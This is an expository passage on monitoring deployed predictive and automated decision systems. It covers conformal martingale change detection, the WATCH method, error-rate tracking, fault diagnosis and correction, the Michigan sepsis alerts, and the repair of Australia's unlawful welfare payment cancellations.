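A single unusual case can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so it will rarely trigger an alarm by itself. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that includes these martingales, and it distinguishes finding unusual cases from testing whether the whole stream still behaves as before. A benefits agency needs both checks, because one unusual claim may deserve an investigation even if the system is sound.

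Here, "nothing has changed" means that the cases are exchangeable, that is, every order of the same cases is equally probable. Seasonal claims are not exchangeable, so a January rush can trigger an alarm that is statistically correct but gives the agency no new information.

### Alarms after a long quiet period

The bet is fair on average, but a typical bettor loses money because a few large winners raise the average. With the multiplier 1.5 − p and no change, wealth typically shrinks by about 4.4% per case, so almost nothing is left after 1,000 cases. If every p-value then fell to 0.1, the bettor would need nearly 150 cases to reach a wealth of 100, instead of 14.

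*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. This is a serious defect in a monitor for a system that may run well for years before it fails.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem by comparing the present wealth with its earlier values. Its version of CUSUM raises an alarm when the wealth has grown c-fold since any earlier point. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier point and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. Both give a weaker guarantee, because a false alarm will come eventually, although the average wait for one is at least c cases. At 10,000 claims a month, c = 10,000 guarantees only that false alarms are at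 least a month apart on average.

If a monitor caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is infinite. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain, a monitor with a 1% cap has at least a 99% chance of running forever without an alarm when nothing changes. The cap suits an alarm that would suspend a benefit system. If an alarm only leads an analyst to look at some files, the agency can tolerate an occasional false one and should prefer a monitor without the cap, which responds faster.

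Even the procedures with restarts can be slow to detect a change. During a quiet period, a bettor who spreads wealth over several kinds of bet ends up with most of it on the bets that lost least, and these may be the wrong bets after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start a new bettor, with a fresh spread of bets, at every case. Dividing one unit of starting wealth among the bettors caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while giving each bettor a full unit controls the average wait before a false alarm.

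In one simulation with a late change, this method raised the alarm about 350 times sooner than the standard martingale. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for a version that also learns its score from the data, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average wait for a false alarm. Lengthening that wait from 10,000 cases to a million therefore increases the delay by only about 50%. They also prove that no method can do better when changes come late.

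### WATCH

A standard martingale also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adjusts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm only when the adjustment fails. It runs two martingales side by side. The input martingale scores each case by its distance from the nearest earlier case. Only the main martingale needs outcome labels, because it scores the gap between the model's prediction and the true outcome.

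When the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones, then uses it to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. In the earlier lending example, applicants with irregular earnings rose from 20% to 50% of the total. Among 100 old borrowers, each of the 20 with irregular earnings would count as 50/20 = 2.5 borrowers, and each of the 80 with steady earnings as 50/80 = 0.625.

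Suppose the model's error for a new borrower is smaller than its errors for eight of the old borrowers with irregular earnings and four of those with steady earnings. Leaving the new borrower out of the count for simplicity, the ordinary p-value is 12/100 = 0.12. The weighted p-value is

(8 × 2.5 + 4 × 0.625)/100 = 0.225.

Once WATCH adjusts for the new mix of borrowers, the error looks less unusual, so the bettor gains less from it. The two martingales together suggest a cause.

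| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift mild enough to adjust for, so no alarm |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

The middle diagnosis is the least reliable. A rise in rents can change both who applies and how often they default. Both martingales would then rise, and WATCH would attribute the whole change to the mix of applicants, even though part of it is concept drift.

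#### Results

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH by making their own changes to data from a US survey of medical spending (33,005 records), bicycle-hire records (17,379), measurements of superconductors (21,263) and two collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the medical data, they made the people younger and better educated after the 500th case. The model's range for each person's spending should contain the true figure 90% of the time, and it still did after the change. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not.

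On lightly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale but missed slightly more necessary ones. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it missed fewer, and its average delay was 130 cases, compared with 170 for the standard martingale.

#### The missing assumption

The first four versions of the paper claimed that the cap on false alarms held for a very wide range of data. While preparing the fifth, Prinster and colleagues used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory and found that the main theorem was false as stated. The theorem needs a further condition, "bag sufficiency", which means that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order.

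Their counterexample uses three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are like coin tosses. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and if they match, the third is another toss. Each p-value, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who bets only then multiplies the stake by 1.5 − 5/12 = 13/12 on average, a profit of 8.3% even though nothing has changed. The game is not fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

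Benefit audits could break the condition if an investigator who has just found an incorrect claim searches the next file more thoroughly. Prinster and colleagues ran WATCH in a covariate-shift setting that treats cases as independent, so the condition holds there automatically and the correction does not change their experimental results.

The tested version of WATCH has other gaps in its false-alarm guarantee. Once it starts to adjust, it compares every new case with the same fixed set of old cases. If that set is unrepresentative, all the later p-values share the error. An exact guarantee would need a new comparison set for every case, or a set large enough to reproduce the true distribution of scores. It would also need exact weights, but the classifier only estimates them. When the model's prediction ranges become too wide to be useful, WATCH also deliberately lowers the p-values so that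 the alarm comes sooner. Anyone who uses WATCH should treat a 1% false-alarm rate as a design target and check it on past data.

### Tracking the error rate directly

An agency with enough labels can ask whether the system now makes too many errors, rather than whether new cases look strange. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this question into an alarm as follows.

1. Before release, staff use labelled cases to calculate an upper bound U on the normal error rate.
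2. They choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase they are willing to accept.
3. After release, they keep updating a lower bound L on the average error rate so far. They calculate L by a method that allows for constant checking.
4. They raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If U is 3% and ε is one percentage point, the alarm comes only when staff can be confident that the average error rate has passed 4%. A manager can read this alarm directly as a sign that errors have increased by more than the agency agreed to accept, unlike a martingale's wealth of 100.

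The method can also correct people's intuitions about which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to read handwritten digits and then blurred the images, drew zigzags on them or moved the digits sideways. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, even though it looks like the least harmful change.

The weakness is that the average includes every case since release. Suppose the error rate is 2% for two years and then jumps to 5%. With a tolerance of one point above 2%, the average takes another year to reach the limit, even with perfect data:

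(24 × 2% + 12 × 5%)/36 = 3%.

Starting a new test at every case removes this drag, but the guarantee then applies to the average wait before a false alarm, and computation grows with the square of the number of cases.

#### Which method is faster

Prinster and colleagues compared the methods after a sudden concept drift, with the chance of any false alarm capped at 1%. The table shows the average number of cases before the alarm. Error tracking has a range of averages because the study calculated the model's prediction ranges in two ways.

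| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

WATCH's ability to adjust slowed detection little, if at all. Both martingales were at least three times as fast as error tracking. One likely reason is that the error tracker recorded only whether each outcome fell outside the predicted range, while the martingales also used the size of the error.

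The difference was much smaller when the team controlled the average wait for a false alarm and restarted the methods. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for error tracking with a restart at every case. On the superconductor data, however, that error tracker took about 216 seconds to run, while WATCH took less than one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas had found that martingales performed much worse in simulations where the mix of outcomes changed. If the change was there from the first case, the martingale did not grow, because it had no unchanged cases to compare with. If the change came after 100 normal cases, the martingale still missed it in most of the 50 runs, although accuracy had fallen by more than ten percentage points. The martingale's wealth also followed similar paths in a harmless slow drift and a very harmful one. Even after a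 successful detection, the wealth can start to fall, because the changed cases gradually come to count as normal.

Each team's experiments suited its own method. Prinster and colleagues tested sudden changes after the monitor had processed many normal cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas tested early and gradual ones. An agency that has labels and can state a tolerable error rate should probably track that rate directly and add a martingale for faster warning of sudden change.

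#### Tracking with only a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels that direct tracking needs. A second model labels all the cases, and people check a small random sample. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

rate according to the second model on unchecked cases + (human rate − second model's rate on the checked sample).

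Suppose the second model labels 3.6% of the agency's unchecked claims as incorrect. In the audited sample, it labels 4% as incorrect, while investigators find that 2% are. The corrected estimate is 3.6% + (2% − 4%) = 1.6%. This correction removes the second model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A poor model can still make the estimate noisier, so the method also adjusts how much weight its labels get.

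The cap on false alarms holds whatever the second model's quality, but it requires true labels for a random sample of cases in every period. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) avoids this requirement by estimating each case's error and raising an alarm when the number of large estimated errors rises significantly. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check, which is a good reason to pay for a small number of human labels in each period.

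### Scores, subgroups and labels

A cap on false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor will detect harmful changes, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any cap. Whether a martingale detects a harmful change depends largely on its score. Vovk and colleagues found this when they trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones, repeating the experiment 1,000 times with an alarm level of 100.

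| Model | Score | Median delay (wines) |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | Distance from the nearest wine in the training data | 29 |
| Neural network | Error, with its direction | 55 |
| Neural network | Size of the error only | 88 |
| Support vector regression | Error, with its direction | 156 |
| Support vector regression | Size of the error only | 720 |

All five scores have the same guarantee, but the slowest took about 25 times as long as the fastest to raise an alarm. In at least a quarter of its runs, the slowest raised no alarm during the 1,000 red wines. The fastest score does not use quality, so it would raise the alarm just as quickly if the model rated red wines perfectly.

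Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a score generally loses information unless it is equivalent to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a case is after the change than before it. Nobody knows this ratio in advance, but staff can at least test several candidate scores on realistic simulated faults before relying on one.

The guarantee also applies to only one monitor at a time. If the agency runs a martingale for each of 20 groups of claimants and sets every alarm level at 100, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 20%. Raising each level to 2,000 brings that maximum back to 1%. With p-values of 0.1, an alarm would then take 23 cases instead of 14, a modest delay for watching each group separately.

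These experiments measure delay in labelled cases rather than days. At 450 audits a month, an agency selects 116 cases in about eight days. Only about 22 of those audits involve claimants with two jobs, so selecting 116 of their cases takes five months. Investigators then need time to establish the truth. The guarantee covers only the kinds of claim that the agency labels.

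## Finding the cause, correcting the system and repairing past decisions

When a monitor raises an alarm, staff know that something has changed but not what. Suppose the benefits agency's rise from 10% to 17% of claims in the high band happened between March and June. Each possible cause needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can make the fault harder to find.

### The order of diagnosis

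A sensible order is to check the data feed first, then the software version, the rules, the mix of cases, the relation between features and outcomes, and how people use the system. The early checks take hours or days and need no outcome labels, while the later ones may wait months for investigators' findings. Problems covered by the early checks can also look like problems covered by the later ones. If staff mistake a broken data feed for a new kind of claimant and retrain the model, they build the fault into the model.

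Staff can check the feed by comparing what the tax office sent with what the model received for 50 recent claims. This would reveal a switch from monthly to weekly pay within an afternoon.

To check the version, they run the stored claims from both months through the old software and the new.

| Share of claims in the high band | March's claims | June's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 11% |
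| New version | 16% | 17% |

The update adds six percentage points with either month's claims, and the change in the claims adds only one. An agency that had kept neither the old inputs nor a working copy of the old version would have only the 10% and 17% figures and could not separate the two effects.

Staff need to check the rules even if the software hasn't changed, because the fault may be that it wasn't updated when the rules changed. They list every change in law or policy since the baseline date and, beside each, the software release that put it into effect or the reason no release was needed. Someone who understands both the law and the code has to read those reasons, because they can be wrong, as was the Australian employment department's reason for leaving its cancellation software unchanged in 2022.

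The remaining point may come from the mix of cases. Suppose self-employed people made 5% of claims in March and 10% in June, and the old version puts 29% of their claims in the high band, against 9% of everyone else's. The expected share in June is then

0.10 × 29% + 0.90 × 9% = 11%,

which accounts for the whole of it. If a gap remained, staff would compare investigators' findings for similar claims before and after the change, to see whether the same answers on the form now go with more mistakes.

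Reviewers examine user behaviour last because they can rarely explain it from logs. Someone has to sit with the officials and find out whether they have begun to overrule the score or to treat it as the final decision.

This order is a default. If the alarm comes the morning after a release, staff should start with the release. After finding one cause, they should keep looking for others. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists five programming errors that the Australian department found in its compliance system between 2020 and 2024, in addition to the unlawful cancellations.

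### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the threshold | The scores still rank cases well, but too many or too few cross the cut-off | Wrong scores stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound, but the stated risks are too high or too low | It cannot improve the ranking |
| Retrain | Features now relate to outcomes differently | It needs many recent, trustworthy labels and a new validation |
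| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | It fails if the world or the law has changed |
| Hand cases to people | The fault affects a group that staff can identify, or the law requires judgment | It is slow, and officials may be out of practice |
| Suspend the system | Wrong decisions do serious harm, or nobody knows the cause | Everyone loses whatever the system did well |

Adjusting the threshold is the quickest of these and the easiest to misuse. The agency could raise its cut-off until only 1,000 claims a month reach the high band. That makes sense if more claims really are incorrect and investigators have time only for the riskiest. But if the update has inflated the scores of self-employed people, a higher cut-off selects too many of their claims and excludes others that should be reviewed. The chart would return to 10% and the alarm would stop, even though the scores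 were still inflated.

Recalibration replaces each stated risk with a corrected one. A common method works with the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Staff estimate the intercept a and slope b from recent labelled cases. Kopanitsa found a slope of 0.71 in an intensive-care model. With that slope and a = 0, a stated risk of 80% becomes about 73%, and 20% becomes about 27%. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer labels than training a model. However, the correction doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the model is no better at identifying who is at greater risk.

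Retraining can improve the ranking, but it is hard to do soon after a change. If self-employed people began making a new kind of mistake in June, a model retrained on records from before June will learn the old pattern. By September the agency has only three months of newer claims, and investigators have not finished with most of them.

An earlier version is available immediately and has already passed validation. Restoring one is the obvious choice for correcting the agency's inflated scores, provided the old software can still read today's data. It would not have helped in the Australian case, because no earlier version had allowed for the official's judgment.

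The more narrowly staff can define the fault, the fewer officials the agency needs to assess the affected cases by hand. At 20 minutes a claim, it would need about 22 full-time officials to assess all 10,000 claims a month, but only two or three for the 1,000 from self-employed people.

Whether an agency can safely suspend a system depends on what happens to people while it is off. Stopping a system that cancels payments lets people keep money they might have lost, but if the system makes payments, people may not receive their money. Staff also need another way to do the work, as the pause of OxRec showed.

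Any of these corrections can introduce a new fault. In April 2020 the Australian department's IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty zone too long, and a later policy change produced a similar one. Together they affected 1,165 people. The department did not release the fixes until August and September 2023, and in February 2024 its staff found that the fixes had created a third error. The software failed to release some people from the penalty zone after an official had removed a demerit from their record, and it wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Replaying stored cases after the repair would probably have caught this error if the set had included a case with a removed demerit.

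### When a system retrains itself

Some organisations retrain their models on a schedule, without deciding each time whether they should. This can keep a model current if complete labels come from outside the system, as when cardholders report fraud. Scheduled retraining is dangerous if the system's own decisions determine which labels exist.

Suppose the share of self-employed people's claims that are incorrect stays at 10%. The agency investigates a share of these claims equal to three times the model's estimate of their risk. When it retrains the model, it counts every uninvestigated claim as correct.

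| Round | Model's estimate of the risk | Share investigated | Incorrect claims per 1,000 | Number found | Rate in the next training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% | 100 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 100 | about 3 | about 0.3% |

After three rounds the system has almost stopped checking a group in which one claim in ten is wrong. This would look like success to managers, because investigators are finding fewer errors. The table assumes that investigators open files at random within the group. If the score helps them pick out the incorrect claims, the decline is slower and may level off, but the recorded error rate still stays below the true rate.

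The agency can break the loop by adding the random audits described earlier, with their weights, to the training data.

Retraining on a faulty data feed can build the fault into the model. If the model retrains while weekly pay is arriving in a field meant for monthly pay, it learns that very low incomes are normal, and it is wrong again when someone repairs the feed. A person should therefore test each new version and the current one on the same randomly audited claims before approving the new one, and staff should keep the old version in working order.

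### The Michigan sepsis alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from its sepsis software, the Epic Sepsis Model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the software was raising false alerts.

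*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect more widely. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which is a change in the mix of cases. Fever had also become weaker evidence of bacterial infection, which is concept drift. A count of alerts does not show how much each change contributed. Retraining was not realistic that month because the disease was new and there were hardly any labels, and an older version of the model would have had the same problem.

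Later work suggests that the pandemic exposed weaknesses the model already had. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on Michigan patients from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by its developer. At the hospital's cut-off, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

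Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that a model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Late predictions are easier because the records already reflect the doctors' suspicions, so including them can make a model look better than it is. A hospital deciding whether to switch such alerts back on should therefore test them at the point when a warning could still change the treatment. It isn't enough for the number of alerts to return to its usual level, since that would only put the hospital back where it was in 2019.

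### Stopping the Australian cancellations

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has taken the longest to repair of the cases here. In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the employment department on another matter noticed that the software left no room for the discretion Parliament had added in April 2022. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellation of payments on 4 July 2024, and its lawyers finished the advice that September. At the average rate of 36 people a month, about 350 people lost their payments between the first warning and the pause, more than 100 of them after the draft arrived.

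The Commonwealth Ombudsman leaves open whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but concludes that by March it knew enough to do so. That seems generous to the department. A pause would have let some people keep payments they might lawfully have lost, while continuing took at least four weeks' income from people already living below the poverty line. When continuing can do so much more harm than pausing, a serious legal doubt is reason enough to stop, and the lawyers can finish their work during the pause.

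The pause was also incomplete. The department did not announce it publicly at the time, and the software went on cancelling payments under the neighbouring section of the act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a letter dated 7 February 2025 that warned someone that one more failure could lead to cancellation, although such cancellations had stopped seven months earlier. An agency suspending a system needs to find everything that depends on it, including its standard letters.

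### Finding and reopening the decisions

After correcting a program, the organisation still has to find the past decisions that the fault affected, reopen them and tell the people concerned. How much of this it can do depends on its records.

Suppose the benefits agency's faulty update ran from April to June. The log records which software version scored each claim, so staff can select the 30,000 claims scored by the faulty one. They run the stored inputs through the corrected software and find 1,800 claims that should not have been in the high band. The log also records what officials did next, so staff can start with the households that lost money. Staff need the version numbers to know which months to search, and they would have to ask 30,000 people for old payslips if the agency had not kept the original inputs.

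In Australia, the decisions were easy to find because the fault affected every cancellation under one section of the act. The department identified 985 cancellations involving 964 people. Of these people, 46% were First Nations, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service, and 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

Reopening the decisions was harder. DEWR, the employment department, said limits on back payments ruled out a practical remedy under social security law, so it used a general government scheme that compensates people for administrative mistakes. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* describes a two-stage review. Reviewers first read the records that the department, Services Australia and the private employment services held about each case. If the original decision had overlooked relevant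 information in those records, the person got the lost money back. In the second stage, the department contacted everyone else to ask about circumstances such as illness, family violence or unstable housing.

By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases and repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of the basic unemployment payment. If most of those recommendations came from the first stage, the files in about two-thirds of cases already contained something the original decision should have considered.

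About 310 people had received no recommendation for payment, and only 54 of them sent more information. The others' silence is poor evidence that they lost nothing, because some of the cancellations were more than three years old and the department's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it.

#### Who should bear the doubt

The department compensated only people whose payments would have continued if an official had exercised the discretion properly. It argued that the compensation scheme requires proof of actual loss in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair because every cancellation was unlawful and took away money for basic needs, whatever a lawful decision might have been.

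The records cannot settle the disagreement because nobody exercised the discretion. There is no judgment to correct, and a reviewer in 2025 can only guess what an official would have decided in 2022. The department made the error, so it seems fairer to resolve the doubt in favour of the people affected. Paying the remaining 313 people the average amount would have cost about A$450,000, and the department could have saved much of the expense of individual reviews. In its first report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had already suggested considering remedies for whole groups as well as case-by-case review.

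The department first wrote to the people affected on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. In its final letters, it told people that they would be paid but not how much. The amount was to come in a separate notice from Services Australia. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a second claim.

### A second fault with many more cases

In September 2024, while changing the software for other reasons, the department found an error in how the software counted a four-week deadline. A person whose payment is on hold has four weeks to "reconnect", for example by contacting their employment adviser, before the department cancels the payment. The four weeks should start when the person receives notice of what to do. Since December 2020, when the department introduced a short period for settling problems before a payment went on hold, the software had counted from the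 earlier notice of the original failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman puts the lost time at two days. The department paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024.

Recomputing past decisions works better for this fault than for the missing discretion. If the logs contain both notices, staff can calculate the correct deadline for every case. They can then look for people who made contact after the false deadline but before the true one. Those people plainly should have kept their payments. The logs cannot show whether the others would have acted in the two days they lost.

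The number of cases is far larger. The department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). At that rate, it would have cancelled about 300,000 between December 2020 and the pause. *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to claim.

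The gap between the figures partly reflects the department's choice of whom to approach. It searches its data for the people most likely to qualify and emails them in batches, starting in October 2026. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) said the department would consider whether someone had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another payment when their payment was cancelled. Anyone else can apply, but they first have to learn that the scheme exists.

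Some of the compensation terms address the Commonwealth Ombudsman's criticisms. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, letters should state what the cancellation was for and when it happened, and people can claim all their losses at once. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that a written statement will usually be enough for the lost payment, while extra losses of up to A$250 need little evidence and larger claims need documents.

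People have to do more to be paid under the new scheme than under the old one. The department reopened all 985 earlier cases itself and paid many people without an application. Now each person has to fill in a form about events up to six years old, after receiving an email at an address they may no longer use. Officials would need years to review 300,000 cases individually, but the department could at least pay automatically wherever the logs show that someone made contact before the true deadline.

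### Switching the system back on

The department restarted the four-week cancellations and the suspensions for people who refuse a job on 26 October 2026. It had corrected the dates, fixed the software so that it sent notices as intended, and rewritten the notices to explain what people must do and by when, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*.

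Cancellations for persistent failures, where the software had bypassed the official's discretion, remain paused. Simon Duggan, who heads the department, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once people make the decisions that require judgment. He will approve each restart only if he is satisfied that the process is lawful and the software works.

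Welfare groups on the department's advisory group objected to the October restart. The Antipoverty Centre and others complained that the department had not adequately shown how the new process deals with unfair and unlawful decisions. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department pointed to its IT changes and to better guidance and training. In 2022, Parliament had required a set of safeguards for automated decisions. These were still in draft when the cancellations resumed, and DEWR was considering comments on them.

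The department could answer part of the objection by running past cancellations through the corrected software and publishing how many deadlines moved and by how much. Outsiders could then check the dates. It is harder to test whether officials use their discretion properly. That would require a review of actual decisions, including those in which an official chose not to cancel.

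## Who can do the reviewing

Nobody has all the knowledge needed to review an automated decision system. In the Australian case, outside lawyers noticed that the software left officials no room for discretion, while the department's own IT staff found the counting error that kept people in the penalty zone too long. A lawyer reading the act would not have seen that error, and a programmer comparing the code with the outdated business rules would have found that they matched.

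### What each reviewer can see

The benefits agency could call on at least six kinds of people.

| Reviewer | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, or another expert in the field | A claim that looks suspicious but is correct, or the reverse | A small change in error rates across thousands of claims |
| Statistician | A rising error rate, a biased sample, a gap between groups | Whether the recorded facts mean what their labels suggest |
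| Software engineer | A wrong conversion, a swapped formula, an unrecorded update | A program that faithfully applies an unlawful rule |
| Lawyer | A decision the law does not allow | A coding error behind a letter that reads correctly |
| Official who uses the score every day | Ignored warnings, workarounds, boxes that people fill in by guesswork | Errors in claims that never reach their desk |
| Claimant | Facts that never entered the record | Whether anyone else has the same problem |

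Some faults can be found only if two of these people work together. In OxRec's records, for example, a statistician would see that someone had a job, but a probation officer would have to explain that the work might be unpaid.

For heart-disease software, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital appoint a named clinical owner and an oversight group with clinical, data-science, quality, privacy and legal expertise. The hospital should also keep its own record of the version in use, even if the provider supplies the technical documents. The named owner seems more important than the oversight group, because a committee that meets every quarter cannot decide at short notice whether to switch the software off.

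A surgeons' white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, proposes a Chief Health AI Officer who would approve clinical AI tools, monitor their performance and retire poor ones. It also suggests that hospitals check doctors' daily use of the tools, much as clinical pharmacists check the use of drugs. A pharmacist has different training from the prescribing doctor and can question an individual dose before the patient takes it.

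These roles are easier to settle before launch. Tian, Zhao and colleagues, in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, describe 18 months of introducing AI at a large hospital in Hebei, China, where some of them worked. The hospital had to suspend one use of AI temporarily because nobody had established who had authority over updates.

### Frontline staff

The people who use a system all day often become its reviewers without anyone planning it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a hospital shift worked by Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences. She checks AI-written patient summaries and orders for errors. She also has to work a shift she had asked not to work, because she could find nobody able to override the scheduling software. A composite from an advocacy institute cannot show how common such days are, but it points to a practical problem.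 If Susan corrects a summary and the hospital doesn't record the correction, the next nurse has to find the same error again.

A single official also has trouble recognising a pattern. Suppose 50 officials share the agency's 10,000 monthly claims, and a software fault affects 2% of them. Each official sees about four odd claims among 200 and can easily put them down to chance. If the officials report only one odd claim in ten, whoever collects the reports still receives 20 about the same fault.

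Reporting therefore has to be quick. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops on monitoring expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. A button on the claim, with room for one line of explanation, would take a busy official less effort and record the claim number.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that hospitals monitor overrides (cases where staff reject the system's output) and near misses as well as actual harm. The number of overrides is hard to interpret alone because it falls both when the system improves and when staff give up challenging its output.

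There is some evidence that involving frontline staff helps a system fit into their work. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 18 studies, the projects that involved clinicians, nurses and IT staff reported smoother introductions and higher trust. But trust is only helpful if the system is reliable, and staff who helped design a tool may be slower to doubt it.

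### Complaints and appeals

A claimant may know that the agency has counted one payslip twice, even if no reviewer could tell from the file. But complaints are a poor measure of how common such errors are. Suppose 700 people a month have correct claims sent to investigators, and 2% of them complain. The agency receives about 14 complaints. If a fault adds another 300 people, it receives about 20, but chance alone typically moves the monthly number by about four.

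The content of the complaints is more useful than the number. If five of the 20 letters mention weekly pay, an engineer can search the log for everyone paid weekly and recalculate their claims, including those of people who never complained. The same check is useful for successful appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so an 80% success rate among appeals doesn't mean that 80% of all decisions are wrong.

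People rarely complain about an overpayment, so an agency that relied on complaints would learn little about the incorrect claims it misses. Many people who lose money do not complain either. Most of the Australians did not reply when the department asked them about their cancelled payments.

### Unclear responsibility, high costs and scarce staff

The workshops were part of the research for NIST AI 800-4, the report Rao and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people from companies, universities and other bodies at the third. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted what people monitor into six categories, shown here with examples for the benefits agency.

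| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Audit a random sample of unflagged claims |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Check that every record from the tax office arrived |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Find out whether officials know what the score means |
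| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Test whether fraudsters can learn which answers avoid investigation |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Compare the software with the current act |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | See whether some towns lose far more income than others |

The first two categories mostly need statisticians and engineers, but the other four need people an IT department may not employ. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues say this may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

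Participants did not agree on who should do the monitoring. They also wanted to know who must repair a fault and who has the power to act on a finding. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls this problem in medicine an "accountability vacuum". Laws usually exist, but nobody has clearly assigned the duties, or nobody carries them out.

Several participants said thorough monitoring is expensive, and some said organisations may avoid it for that reason. Keeping a person in the process adds to the cost. Participants also found it hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

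NIST AI 800-4 collects informed opinions, so it cannot show how common any of these problems is. It also concentrates on generative AI, which produces text or images, rather than on the scoring systems many agencies use. The difficulties with money, staff and responsibility seem unlikely to depend much on the type of system.

### How many hospitals monitor their systems

Better data are available for hospitals than for most sectors. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals from 2024, when 71% used predictive AI connected to their patient records. The table covers those hospitals.

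| Check | For all or most models | For at least some models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

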